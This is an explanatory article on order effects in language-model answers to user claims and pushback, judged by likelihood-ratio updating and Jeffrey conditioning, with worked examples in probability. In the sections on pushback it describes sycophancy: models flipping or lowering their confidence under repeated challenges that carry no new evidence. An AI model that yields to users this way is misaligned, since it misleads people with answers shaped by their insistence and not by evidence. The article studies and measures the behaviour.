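# Does the order of user claims and challenges change a language model's answer? Order effects judged by Jeffrey conditioning and likelihood-ratio updating

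## What does it mean for a model's answer to depend on the order of what users say?

Large language models generate text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, computing a probability for every token in their vocabulary at each step. A chat assistant built on such a model takes the whole conversation as input for each reply, so both the content and the order of earlier messages can affect its answer. An order effect occurs when the same messages in a different order lead to a different final answer. Psychologists have studied order effects in people in many settings, including jury decisions and first impressions. With language models, the practical worry is that whoever speaks first or last will get the answer they want regardless of the evidence.

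It is harder to tell whether an order effect is a mistake, because there is more than one formal rule for revising beliefs. Updating by fixed likelihood ratios gives the same result in either order, but Jeffrey conditioning, which the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed for uncertain evidence, can give different results when the same inputs are reordered.

For example, a model might be asked a question with two options, A and B, and start with a credence of 0.8 in A and 0.2 in B. It then receives two messages, one claiming that the answer is B and the other that it is A. The wording of each message stays fixed and only their order varies. The model shows an order effect if its final credence in A after "B, then A" differs from its final credence in A after "A, then B".

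### Credence, odds and likelihood ratios

A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a number between 0 and 1. *Bayesian Epistemology*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of someone who is 80% confident in a possibility and so has a credence of 0.8 in it. Credences in rival possibilities, exactly one of which is true, must sum to 1. The standard way to revise credences after learning a fact for certain is conditioning. It sets the credence in every possibility the fact rules out to 0, then multiplies the remaining credences by a common factor so that they sum to 1 again, which keeps the ratios among them the same.

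In the example, the model learns for certain only that a user wrote "the answer is B", not that the answer is B. How much the message should change the model's credence in B depends on how often users write this when they are right and when they are wrong. Suppose a user would write it with probability 0.6 if B is correct and 0.15 if A is correct. Before the message, the model's credence that A is correct and the user writes "the answer is B" is 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.12, and its credence that B is correct and the user writes this is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. The message rules out every possibility in which the user wrote something else. The two remaining possibilities have equal credence, so each rises to 0.5, and the model is now undecided.

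Odds make the same number quicker to calculate. The odds of a statement are its credence divided by the credence in its negation, so a credence of 0.8 corresponds to odds of 4 to 1. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the statement is true, divided by its probability if the statement is false. For statement A and the message "it is B", that is 0.15 / 0.6 = 1/4. New odds equal old odds times the likelihood ratio, a form of Bayes' theorem that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) derives. Here the new odds are 4 × 1/4 = 1, which is a credence of 0.5. The Bayes factor is the new odds divided by the old odds. It equals the likelihood ratio of a fact when the change comes from learning that fact for certain, but one can compute it for a change in credence with any cause.

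Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, and they turn the multiplication into addition. The model starts at ln 4, about 1.39. The message for B subtracts 1.39 and leaves zero, which is a credence of 0.5. If the message for A is equally strong in the other direction, it adds 1.39. A sum does not depend on the order of its terms, so both conversations end where they began:

| Order of messages | Start | After the first message | After the second message |
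|---|---|---|---|
| B, then A | 0.80 (4 to 1) | 0.50 (1 to 1) | 0.80 (4 to 1) |
| A, then B | 0.80 (4 to 1) | 0.94 (16 to 1) | 0.80 (4 to 1) |

Two updates commute if they give the same final credences in either order. Jacobs (2025), in *Commutativity of probabilistic belief revision*, compares them to two gifts of money, which leave the recipient equally rich in either order, though the emotional effect may be quite different. Human judgment is sensitive to order where Bayesian updating is not, and Jacobs considers this mismatch underexplored.

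The middle column of the table can be misleading. The message for B lowers the credence in A by 30 percentage points when it comes first and by only 14 when it comes second, although its likelihood ratio is the same in both places. A given likelihood ratio moves a probability by fewer percentage points when the probability is near 0 or 1. Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, an online tutorial, shows this with five successive updates of 2 to 1, which raise a credence from 50% to 67%, 80%, 89%, 94% and 97%. The steps shrink in percentage points but are equal in log-odds. If we measure a message's influence in percentage points, we can therefore find an order effect in a reasoner that has none, so the safe comparison is between the two final credences.

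### Reading a credence from a model

All of this requires a number for the model's initial confidence. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, sort the techniques for getting this number into three main groups. An experimenter can look at the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens of an answer, ask the same question many times and count how often the model gives each answer, or ask the model to state how confident it is.

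Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, applied all three techniques to the same multiple-choice questions. For the token reading, they took the probability of each option letter at the point where the answer begins and divided it by the total for all the option letters. If "A" has a probability of 0.60 and "B" has 0.15, with the rest spread over irrelevant tokens, the credence in A is 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.8. For the sampling reading, they asked the model each question ten times and took the share of the most frequent answer, so eight answers of A would also give 0.8. The stated reading is the percentage the model writes beside its answer.

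The three often disagree, partly because sampling depends on temperature, a setting the user chooses that controls how predictable the model's choice of tokens is. The standard formula divides the log-odds between any two tokens by the temperature. A model with odds of 4 to 1 for answer A at a temperature of 1 therefore has odds of 16 to 1 at a temperature of 0.5, and A's share of its answers rises from 80% to about 94%, though the model itself has not changed. Keeling and Street suggest a temperature of 1, with no truncation of unlikely tokens, as the least arbitrary choice. They argue that even then, nobody has a positive account of why the spread of answers should track a credence.

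Token probabilities have a different weakness because they attach to strings of text, while credences attach to propositions. A model can affirm something with "yes", "sure" or "absolutely", and it may also put some probability on "probably", which is neither a yes nor a no. Option letters remove much of this difficulty but not the dependence on wording. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) tested five open models on four sets of questions, holding each answer fixed and varying only the text before it. The average probability of the answer's tokens was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, which also asked for a confidence. Most of the shift came from the instruction. The ranking of the answers changed too, so no simple rescaling would remove the difference. Order experiments also change the text before an answer,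 so the final request for the answer has to be worded identically in both orders, or its effect will mix with the effect of the order.

A stated percentage is sampled text, so chance affects it too. It is also unclear how models produce it. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) contrasts two accounts, one in which the number simply reports the token probabilities and one in which it reflects a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. Terranova and colleagues found models stating less than 25% confidence in their chosen answer to a four-option question, which is too low if the chosen option is the most likely one. Across the 23 model variants they tested, all with 32 billion parameters or fewer, token probabilities matched accuracy best on multiple-choice questions and stated percentages matched it worst.

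Models also tend to state numbers near the ends of the scale. Jhang (2026) points out in *Hearsay or Fact?* that if a model already reports 100%, supporting information cannot raise the figure, so a study of updating cannot detect its influence. In the running example, if a model started at a stated 100% for A, that number could not rise after a first message for A, even if the message had an effect. Asking for five weighted estimates instead of one reduced the share of answers at the extremes in all 15 of Jhang's formal configurations, by between 6.5 and 39 percentage points.

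Any of these readings can serve as "the model's credence" in the arithmetic, as long as the same one is used throughout. Whether models have credences in the sense that people do is a separate question, and Keeling and Street judge the evidence inconclusive.

### Conflicting claims and repeated challenges

Primacy occurs when earlier information influences a final judgment more than later information does, and recency is the opposite. *Learning about causal relations that change over time* describes a common design in causal learning research that can distinguish the two. Participants see a cause that promotes an effect during the first half of the experiment and prevents it during the second half, or the reverse, so that the average relation is zero. A final judgment that leans toward the first half is evidence of primacy. Similarly, in the two-message example, the model shows recency if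 its final credence in A is lower when the message for B comes last, and primacy if it is lower when that message comes first. Detecting either effect requires comparing two conversations. *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (2026) uses a version of this design in which one assertion comes from a user and the other from a document, and either may come first.

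A user may challenge an answer repeatedly without offering anything new. This repetition raises a separate question from order, because swapping two identical challenges leaves the conversation unchanged. Only the number of challenges varies. Pushback is any user message that doubts, disputes or rejects the model's answer, whether or not it names another. *Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment with a single round of pushback. The model answers a classification question, a simulated user challenges the answer, and the experimenters compare the model's answers before and after the challenge. Some challenges carry almost no content ("Are you sure?"), while others cite an authority, such as a teacher who called the answer wrong. A flip is a change in the stated answer between two points in a conversation. To study repetition, an experimenter can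 send the same challenge several times and record when, if ever, the model flips.

Counting the times a model switches its answer during a conversation can suggest an order effect that is absent from the final credences. If the two messages in the example were slightly stronger, with ratios of 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, a perfect Bayesian given the order "B, then A" would drop to a credence of 0.44 in A, switch its answer to B, and then switch back. Given "A, then B", it would never switch. Both conversations would end at a credence of 0.8 in A.

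A flip is also different from sycophancy, which means giving a user's view more weight than the support for it warrants. The evidence in the last example required the switch to B, so that flip was not sycophantic. A model can also be sycophantic without flipping. If a user's claim is pure guesswork, with a likelihood ratio of 1, it should not change the model's probability for A, so a fall from 0.8 to 0.6 is sycophantic even though the model still answers A.

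### Why order dependence alone does not show irrationality

Suppose an experiment finds a real difference between the two final credences. Whether that difference is irrational depends on which updating rule is right. If the right rule is to multiply the odds by fixed likelihood ratios, any difference is an error, and we can sometimes identify which error. *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating* models a reasoner who underweights prior belief, which leads to a recency effect. For example, suppose a reasoner halves its log-odds each time a message arrives, then adds the new evidence in full. Its prior weight, the factor that multiplies the earlier log-odds, is 0.5, compared with 1 for a Bayesian. In the running example, this reasoner finishes at 0.74 when the message for A comes last and at 0.41 when the message for B does. Jeffrey conditioning takes new credences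 as inputs instead of likelihood ratios, and under that rule order can matter even without underweighting.

The verdict also depends on what the messages convey, and models respond to that. Jhang gave models a sentence that bore on a hypothesis, introduced either as "something else you learned" or as something that "someone said". In 13 of the 15 configurations, the sentence moved the stated probability less when it was introduced as hearsay. The difference was 2.0 to 8.9 points, while the probability moved in the expected direction by 16 to 29 points overall. Some discount for hearsay seems reasonable, but Jhang makes no claim about how large it should be, because the data give only the direction in which each sentence should move the probability.

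Who is speaking matters for a similar reason. If one user writes "it is B" and then "it is A", the natural reading is that the user noticed a mistake and withdrew the first claim. Only the message for A then counts, and the model should end at odds of 16 to 1, a credence of 0.94. In the opposite order, only the message for B counts, and the model should end at 0.5. Ordinary conditioning produces this large recency effect because "it is A" from someone who has just said B is different evidence, with a different likelihood ratio, from "it is A" on its own. If the messages come from two strangers who have not seen each other's messages, the model has no such reason to discard the earlier claim. With independent messages of equal strength, it should return to 0.8 in both orders.

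## Why do Jeffrey updates depend on order when likelihood-ratio updates do not?

Ordinary conditioning needs a fact learned for certain, such as the fact that a user wrote a particular message. Jeffrey thought that perception often doesn't supply such a fact. In his chapter *Decision*, he recalls seeing Mayor Dinkins on Broadway. He and his wife ended up with no doubt who the man was, but they had no hope of listing the sensations that convinced them. Diaconis and Zabell (1982), in *Updating Subjective Probability*, describe a radio listener who knows that either Olivier or Gielgud is about to read Shakespeare. After hearing the voice, the listener thinks it is fairly likely to be Olivier. They write that demanding a list of vocal features to condition on would be "a logician's parody of a complex psychological process".

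Jeffrey conditioning starts from the effect of such an experience on the reasoner's credences. The reasoner chooses a partition with members E₁, E₂ and so on, and sets new credences q₁, q₂ and so on for them directly. The new credence in any other statement H is then

P′(H) = Σᵢ P(H | Eᵢ) qᵢ

where P(H | Eᵢ) is the old credence in H on the assumption that Eᵢ is true. The new credence in H is thus an average of the old conditional credences, weighted by the new credences in the partition. If one of the weights is 1 and the others are 0, the formula reduces to ordinary conditioning.

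Jeffrey's best-known example is a piece of cloth seen by candlelight. The cloth looks green, but it could be blue or even violet. Suppose the observer also cares whether the cloth will sell tomorrow, and has these credences:

| Colour | Credence before looking | Credence after looking | Credence in a sale, given the colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Blue | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
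| Violet | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.80 |

Before the look by candlelight, the credence in a sale is 0.30 × 0.40 + 0.30 × 0.40 + 0.40 × 0.80 = 0.56. Afterwards it is 0.70 × 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.40 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.42. It falls because the look made violet less likely, and violet cloth is the most likely to sell.

The calculation uses the last column twice without changing it. This is the rule's one assumption, which Jeffrey called rigidity. The experience may change the credences in the colours, but not any credence conditional on a colour. If the candle also revealed a tear in the cloth, a sale would become less likely whatever the colour, and the formula would give the wrong answer.

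The assumption is sometimes reasonable. Diaconis and Zabell imagine a surgeon considering three future operations who hears that another hospital succeeded in 80 of 100. The report is informative about how many of the three will succeed but not about which ones. The surgeon can therefore set new credences for zero, one, two and three successes and keep the old credences for their order conditional on that number. If the credence in exactly two successes rises to 0.384, and the surgeon initially considered the three possible sequences with two successes equally likely, each sequence gets 0.128. Diaconis and Zabell stress that mathematics cannot settle whether the assumption holds, so the reasoner has to check it at every update.

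A Jeffrey update depends on the choice of partition as well as the new credences assigned to it. Diaconis and Zabell show that any change of credences can be written as a Jeffrey update on some partition, provided that the old and new credences are positive for the same possibilities. That partition groups together the possibilities whose credences changed by the same factor. Jeffrey's rule therefore excludes no such change until the partition is specified. Once each input's partition is specified, the rule determines how order affects the result, and the effect is most extreme when two inputs concern the same partition.

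### Two inputs on the same partition

Suppose the observer then takes the cloth to a window and sets green to 0.10, blue to 0.30 and violet to 0.60. The candlelight did not change the conditional credences, so the last column of the table still applies. The credence in a sale becomes 0.10 × 0.40 + 0.30 × 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.64. This sum uses none of the color credences set by candlelight. If the observer had used the window first and the candle second, the credence would have gone to 0.64 and then to 0.42, the same value the candle alone gives.

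The same is true of any partition. If the first input sets the credences in its members to q₁, q₂ and so on, and the second sets them to r₁, r₂ and so on, the final credence in H is

P″(H) = Σᵢ P′(H | Eᵢ) rᵢ = Σᵢ P(H | Eᵢ) rᵢ

The second equality holds because the first update kept the conditional credences fixed. *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators* (2022) says the later input "overwrites" or "forgets" the earlier one, and advises care when two uncertain inputs are incompatible.

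In the two-option question from the previous section, the model starts at a credence of 0.8 in A. Suppose one input sets A to 0.3 and another sets it to 0.9. The model finishes at whichever value is set last, and it would do so from any starting credence strictly between 0 and 1. This is complete recency, and primacy is impossible because the earlier input has no influence on the result. Likewise, after ten inputs on one partition, only the tenth affects the final credences. The exception is an input that sets some member's credence to exactly 0. The old credences conditional on that member are then undefined, and the rule cannot raise the member's credence again.

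Repeating a Jeffrey update also leaves every credence unchanged if the credence in A is already 0.3 and the update sets it to 0.3 again. Under a fixed likelihood ratio, each further independent piece of evidence would change the credence in A again.

*Getting Wiser from Multiple Data* (2024) proves a related result for evidence that arrives in one batch. It defines a Jeffrey update on several pieces of evidence as a weighted average of the separate Bayesian updates. The weights depend only on proportions, so multiplying the count of every piece of evidence by the same whole number leaves the result unchanged. If eight of ten reports point to A and two to B, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and they stay the same with eighty reports for A and twenty for B. Under likelihood-ratio updating, ten times as many independent reports would move the log-odds ten times as far.

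### Two inputs on different partitions

When inputs concern different but related questions, as they often do, the later input no longer completely erases the effect of the earlier one. Let E be the statement that a museum is open today, and F the statement that its café is open. Usually both are open or both are closed. A visitor starts with a credence of 0.4 that both are open, 0.1 that only the museum is, 0.1 that only the café is, and 0.4 that neither is, so E and F each start at 0.5.

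The visitor then half-hears a recorded announcement over a bad phone line, which sets their credence in E to 0.8. They also glimpse the café's windows, which look dark, and this sets their credence in F to 0.3.

Suppose the phone call comes first. The credence in E must rise from 0.5 to 0.8, so the visitor multiplies the credences in both possibilities where the museum is open by 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6. The credence that it is closed falls from 0.5 to 0.2, so the visitor multiplies the credences in the other two possibilities by 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. Multiplying both parts of E by the same number keeps the credence in F conditional on E unchanged, as rigidity requires. The credence in F rises to 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, because an open museum makes an open café more likely.

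The glimpse of the windows then brings F from 0.68 down to 0.3. The visitor multiplies the two possibilities in which the café is open by 0.3 / 0.68 ≈ 0.441, and the two in which it is closed by 0.7 / 0.32 ≈ 2.188:

| Phone call first | Both open | Museum only | Café only | Neither | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.400 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.400 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Set E to 0.8 | 0.640 | 0.160 | 0.040 | 0.160 | 0.800 | 0.680 |
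| Set F to 0.3 | 0.282 | 0.350 | 0.018 | 0.350 | 0.632 | 0.300 |

If the glimpse comes first, the visitor multiplies the possibilities with an open café by 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6 and the others by 0.7 / 0.5 = 1.4. This lowers E to 0.24 + 0.14 = 0.38. The phone call then raises E from 0.38 to 0.8, with multipliers of 0.8 / 0.38 ≈ 2.105 for an open museum and 0.2 / 0.62 ≈ 0.323 for a closed one:

| Glimpse first | Both open | Museum only | Café only | Neither | E | F |
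|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.400 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.400 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Set F to 0.3 | 0.240 | 0.140 | 0.060 | 0.560 | 0.380 | 0.300 |
| Set E to 0.8 | 0.505 | 0.295 | 0.019 | 0.181 | 0.800 | 0.525 |

If the phone call comes before the glimpse, the visitor ends with credences of 0.632 in E and 0.3 in F. If the glimpse comes first, the credences are 0.8 and 0.525. The last input sets the credence in its own proposition exactly, but the earlier one still has some influence. For example, E ends at 0.632 after the phone call and then the glimpse, but would be only 0.38 after the glimpse alone.

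The credence in E changes in the second step of the first table because an update on F preserves credences conditional on F but not the credence in E itself. After the phone call, the credence in E is 0.64 / 0.68 ≈ 0.941 if the café is open and 0.16 / 0.32 = 0.5 if it is closed. Jeffrey's formula combines these as 0.3 × 0.941 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.632. The 0.8 that the phone call produced affects this result only through the two conditional credences.

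### When two Jeffrey updates commute

Writing out both calculations for a single possibility shows where they part. For "both open", each order multiplies the starting credence of 0.4 by the two target credences, 0.8 and 0.3, and then divides by the credences that E and F had just before their updates. In the order "E, then F", those were 0.5 and 0.68. In the order "F, then E", they were 0.38 for E and 0.5 for F:

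- E, then F: 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.3 / (0.5 × 0.68) = 0.282
- F, then E: 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.3 / (0.38 × 0.5) = 0.505

The numerators are identical, so the results can differ only because each update changes the credences the other starts from. Diaconis and Zabell prove that two Jeffrey updates commute if and only if updating on E alone would leave the credences in F and its alternatives unchanged, and updating on F alone would leave the credences in E and its alternatives unchanged. They call this condition Jeffrey independence. The museum example fails both parts of this condition, because the phone call moves F from 0.5 to 0.68 and the glimpse moves E from 0.5 to 0.38.

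Two Jeffrey updates give the same result in either order if neither changes the credences that the other sets. For example, four defendants, a, b, c and d, are equally likely to be the thief. Evidence that the thief was probably left-handed raises the combined credence in the left-handed defendants, a and b, to 0.8. Evidence that the thief was probably a woman raises the combined credence in the female defendants, a and c, to 0.7. Half of the left-handed defendants are women, and so are half of the right-handed ones, so the evidence about handedness does not change the credence that the thief is a woman. Likewise, the evidence about sex does not change the credence that the thief is left-handed. Both orders end with 0.56 for a, 0.24 for b, 0.14 for c and 0.06 for d.

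Handedness and sex are independent in the ordinary sense in this example, and Diaconis and Zabell show that Jeffrey updates on independent partitions always commute, whatever credences the inputs specify. The converse depends on how many members the partitions have. If a partition has only two members and its input changes their credences, Jeffrey independence requires ordinary independence. E and F are dependent in the museum example, so a change to the credence in E could not commute with a change to the credence in F, even with numbers other than 0.8 and 0.3.

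Jeffrey updates on two related partitions can commute for particular inputs when each partition has three or more members. Suppose green and blue cloth are each equally likely to be wool, cotton or silk, while violet cloth is usually silk. An experience that only moves credence from green to blue doesn't change credence in any fabric. If another experience only moves credence between two fabrics with the same colour probabilities, the two updates commute, even though colour and fabric are related.

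An equivalent test uses only the end results. Two Jeffrey updates commute exactly when, in both orders, the earlier input still holds after the later update. The test must cover both orders because one order can satisfy both inputs while the other does not. In the museum example, suppose the glimpse had set F to 0.68 instead of 0.3. After the phone call, F is already 0.68, so the glimpse changes nothing and the visitor ends with E at 0.8 and F at 0.68. With the glimpse first, E rises to 0.608, and the phone call then raises E to 0.8 and F to 0.785. Diaconis and Zabell give a similar case to show that the result can depend on the order of the updates even when the input credences are consistent with each other.

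The order effect shrinks if the visitor keeps alternating between the two original inputs. If each round ends by returning F to 0.3, the credence in E approaches 0.8, reaching 0.632 after the first round, 0.782 after the second and 0.798 after the third. Statisticians use the same procedure, called iterated proportional fitting, to adjust a table until its rows and columns have the required totals. As Diaconis and Zabell explain, it converges on the table that has both sets of totals and is closest to the original, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler number. There is only one such table, so both orders approach the same final credences, with E at 0.8 and F at 0.3.

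### Bayes factors as inputs

The Jeffrey inputs so far have been target credences, and a target does not show how strong the new evidence is. If the credence in F starts at 0.5, mild evidence against an open café brings it to 0.3. If it has already risen to 0.68, it takes stronger evidence to reach 0.3. According to Wagner's *Postscript to Richard Jeffrey's Conditioning, Kinematics, and Exchangeability*, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap made this point to Jeffrey in letters in the late 1950s. The new credences in a partition depend on all the evidence the reasoner has, so they cannot represent the latest experience alone.

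Bayes factors measure how much evidence each input contributes. In the order "E, then F", the glimpse lowers the odds of F from 0.68 / 0.32 = 2.125 to 0.3 / 0.7 ≈ 0.429, a Bayes factor of about 0.20. When the glimpse comes first, it lowers them from 1 to the same 0.429, a Bayes factor of about 0.43. The phone call has a Bayes factor of 4 if it comes first and about 6.5 if it comes second. The two orders therefore use the same targets but contain different amounts of evidence, and each input is stronger when it comes second.

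Hartry Field rewrote Jeffrey's rule in 1978 so that its inputs no longer depend on the earlier credences. For a partition with several members, the Bayes factor of one member against another is the new ratio of their credences divided by the old ratio. Field gives each member Eᵢ a number Gᵢ, which is the geometric mean of its Bayes factors against all the members, including itself. The new credence in H is then

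P′(H) = Σᵢ Gᵢ P(H and Eᵢ) / Σᵢ Gᵢ P(Eᵢ)

The numerator reweights each possibility, and the denominator rescales the results so that all credences sum to 1. For the phone call, with a Bayes factor of 4, the weights are √4 = 2 for an open museum and 1/2 for a closed one. Only their ratio matters, because the denominator cancels any common multiple, so we can write the input as 4 to 1. For a single update, Field's formula gives the same credences as Jeffrey's original. The two can differ over a series of updates, because Field's formula lets us hold the factors fixed instead of the targets.

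In the museum example, the phone call has a factor of 4 to 1 in favour of an open museum, and the glimpse has a factor of 3 to 7, which counts against an open café. Applied to the starting credences, these factors give 0.8 for E and 0.3 for F, the same values the original inputs gave when they came first. But the visitor now applies the same factor whether the experience comes first or second.

If the phone call comes first, the credences become 0.64, 0.16, 0.04 and 0.16, as before, and F is 0.68. The visitor then multiplies the credences of the possibilities with an open café by 3 and those with a closed one by 7. This gives weights of 1.92, 1.12, 0.12 and 1.12, which sum to 4.28. Dividing each weight by 4.28 gives the new credences.

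If the glimpse comes first, the credences become 0.24, 0.14, 0.06 and 0.56, and E stands at 0.38. The visitor multiplies the possibilities with an open museum by 4 and leaves the others alone. The weights are 0.96, 0.56, 0.06 and 0.56, which sum to 2.14. Dividing by 2.14 gives the same credences as before:

| | Both open | Museum only | Café only | Neither | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone call, then glimpse | 0.449 | 0.262 | 0.028 | 0.262 | 0.710 | 0.477 |
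| Glimpse, then phone call | 0.449 | 0.262 | 0.028 | 0.262 | 0.710 | 0.477 |

The final probabilities of E and F both differ from their targets in the earlier version. The phone call raised the probability of F to 0.68, and the glimpse lowers it only to 0.477. Both pieces of evidence count in full, but they shift the probabilities in opposite directions, so each limits the other's effect.

The order of likelihood-ratio updates does not matter because each experience multiplies the weight of each possibility by a fixed number. For "both open", the phone call multiplies the weight by 4 and the glimpse multiplies it by 3, which gives 0.4 × 4 × 3 = 4.8 in either order. The other three weights are 0.1 × 4 × 7 = 2.8, 0.1 × 1 × 3 = 0.3 and 0.4 × 1 × 7 = 2.8. Dividing each weight by the total, 10.7, gives the credences in the table. Rescaling between the two steps multiplies all four weights by the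 same number, which cancels in this final division.

Ordinary updating by likelihood ratios works this way too. Suppose the visitor learns for certain a fact that is four times as probable if the museum is open as if it is closed, regardless of the café's status. Conditioning on it multiplies the four credences by the same 4 to 1. Jacobs illustrates the result with a belief about the mix of birds in an area, revised after one bird count and again after another a year later. Processing the counts in the opposite order leads to the same final distribution.

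Wagner (2002), in *Probability Kinematics and Commutativity*, turned Field's observation into a general theorem. Suppose two reasoners start with the same credences and each make one Jeffrey update on E and one on F, but in opposite orders. If the Bayes factors for the update on E are the same for both reasoners, and so are the factors for the update on F, both end with the same credences. Field had suggested that the factors measure the direct effect of a stimulus on the senses. Wagner's theorem does not need this physical reading, to which Daniel Garber raised an objection about repeated stimuli.

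Wagner also proved a converse, so in most cases matching Bayes factors are necessary as well as sufficient for both orders to give the same final credences. The converse assumes that any two members of one partition are both compatible with some single member of the other, and vice versa. The museum example meets this condition, since all four combinations are possible. The factors for the original inputs were 4 and 0.20 in one order and 6.5 and 0.43 in the other, so the final credences had to differ.

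Two inputs on the same partition do not meet the condition, because each member of the partition overlaps only with itself. For example, the museum being open is compatible with no other member. In this case, different pairs of Bayes factors can produce the same overall change in the odds. A factor of 2 followed by one of 6 multiplies the odds by 12, and so does a factor of 3 followed by one of 4.

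The theorem also explains Jeffrey independence. If an update on E leaves the credence in F at 0.5, then setting F to 0.3 requires the same Bayes factor before or after that update. If the update on E changes the credence in F, setting F to 0.3 afterwards requires a different factor. Wagner shows that when inputs are given as target credences, the Bayes factors are identical in both orders if and only if Diaconis and Zabell's condition holds. This result does not settle whether a reasoner should keep the factors the same, and philosophers disagree about whether order dependence is a defect of Jeffrey's rule at all.

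### Why ratios of probabilities are not enough

Jeffrey tried to simplify Field's approach and made a mistake that shows why the inputs have to be ratios of odds. In a 1988 paper, he proposed using relevance quotients, which are new probabilities divided by old ones. When the phone call raises E from 0.5 to 0.8, the relevance quotients are 1.6 for an open museum and 0.4 for a closed one. They look simpler than Field's numbers, and they work for a single update. Jeffrey's *Decision* contains a version of his rule in which the quotient for H is the average of the quotients for the members of the partition, weighted by their old credences conditional on H. Given an open café, the old credence in an open museum is 0.8, so the quotient for F is 0.8 × 1.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 1.36, which raises F from 0.5 to 0.68, as in the table.

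The problem arises when someone applies the quotients from one order in the other. After the phone call, the glimpse lowered the credence in an open café (F) from 0.68 to 0.3 and raised the credence in a closed one from 0.32 to 0.7. The quotients of new to old credence were therefore 0.441 and 2.188. If the visitor applies them at the start, when both credences are 0.5, the results are 0.221 for open and 1.094 for closed. These are not probabilities, because the second is greater than 1 and they sum to 1.314.

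A relevance quotient above 1 can multiply only credences small enough to keep the result at or below 1. A quotient of 2 requires an old probability of at most 0.5, and a quotient of 2.188 requires one of at most about 0.457. A Bayes factor has no such restriction, because multiplying any positive odds by any positive number gives odds that correspond to a credence between 0 and 1.

Wagner found the same fault in Jeffrey's own example, though arithmetic errors in the original table had helped hide it. Four possibilities have probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. One update sets the combined probability of two of them to 0.5, and another does the same for a different pair. When Wagner corrected the arithmetic and applied the quotients in the reverse order, the intermediate probabilities summed to 441/437, about 1.009. The final credences were still correct because the order of multiplication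 does not matter, but the reasoner's intermediate credences would not have been a probability distribution.

Jeffrey worked out the remedy after learning of the error but never published it. Wagner, who had discussed it with him in the late 1990s, later published it. The remedy is to divide the probabilities by their total after each step, so that they sum to 1 again. In the museum example, dividing 0.221 and 1.094 by 1.314 gives credences of 0.168 and 0.832. Applying the quotients for the phone call and rescaling again brings E to 0.632 and F to 0.3, the same credences as in the original order.

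The rescaling changes the quotients. The glimpse now multiplies the credence that the café is open by 0.336 instead of 0.441, and the credence that it is closed by 1.664 instead of 2.188. Both quotients shrink by the same proportion, so their ratio is still 0.20, the Bayes factor of the glimpse when it came second.

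## Is order dependence a flaw in Jeffrey's rule?

The objection to Jeffrey's rule starts from a plausible thought about evidence. Weisberg (2009), in *Commutativity or Holism?*, gives the example of a detective who finds the murder weapon in the maid's room and then hears testimony about her alibi. A detective who hears the testimony first and then finds the weapon should end up just as suspicious of her. In full, the argument against the rule has three premises:

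1. People who learn the same things in opposite orders should end with the same credences.
2. Two people learn the same thing about a partition if they end up with the same new credences in its members.
3. Two Jeffrey updates that set the same new credences can give different results when their order is reversed.

If all three are true, Jeffrey's rule sometimes gives the wrong result. The arithmetic in the museum example has already shown that the third is true, so the dispute is about the other two.

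The first premise has apparent exceptions. A driver who sees a traffic light turn from red to green should expect something different from one who sees it turn from green to red. Pettigrew and Weisberg (2025), in *Jeffrey Pooling*, imagine a pundit who gives a serious opinion if interviewed first, but is so insulted by going second that they adopt wild views. In both cases, though, changing the order also changes what is learned. "Red, then green" is a different fact about the light from "green, then red", and the offended pundit says something different. The premise is much harder to deny when someone both sees and hears rain on the window and wants to know only whether it is raining. The objection requires only some cases like this.

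### Equal credences from unequal evidence

Lange (2000), in *Is Jeffrey Conditionalization Defective By Virtue of Being Non-Commutative?*, rejects the second premise, arguing that reversing the order of the new credences does not reverse the order of the experiences behind them. Weisberg illustrates this with a jellybean in dim light. One observer's first glance raises their credence that the bean is red from 0.1 to 0.8, and a second glance raises it to 0.9. Another observer goes from 0.1 to 0.9 and then down to 0.8. Although they adopt the same two credences in opposite orders, they can't have had the same two glances in opposite orders, because the glance that took the first observer to 0.8 was strong evidence for red, while the one that took the second observer to 0.8 was evidence against it.

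The Bayes factors show how different the glances were:

| | First glance | Bayes factor | Second glance | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First observer | 0.1 to 0.8 | 36 | 0.8 to 0.9 | 2.25 |
| Second observer | 0.1 to 0.9 | 81 | 0.9 to 0.8 | 0.44 |

Wagner concludes that identical learning means identical Bayes factors, not identical new probabilities. He accepts the premise about order as uncontroversial but calls the premise about equal credences "profoundly mistaken". Suppose the second observer really had the same glances as the first, in reverse order. The weak glance, with a Bayes factor of 2.25, would raise their credence from 0.1 to 0.2, and the strong one, with a factor of 36, would raise it from 0.2 to 0.9. Both observers would finish at 0.9, so there would be no order effect.

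Gyenis (2014), in *Bayes rules all*, reaches the same verdict with a different argument that also covers updates on different questions. Alice and Bob both start with a credence of 2/3 that it will rain. They think RoboCop has an even chance of getting wet if it rains and will stay dry if it doesn't. Alice lowers her credence in rain to 1/2 and then raises her credence in a wet RoboCop to 1/2. Bob sets the same two values in the opposite order. Alice's final credence that it will rain and RoboCop will get wet is 1/2, and Bob's is 1/3.

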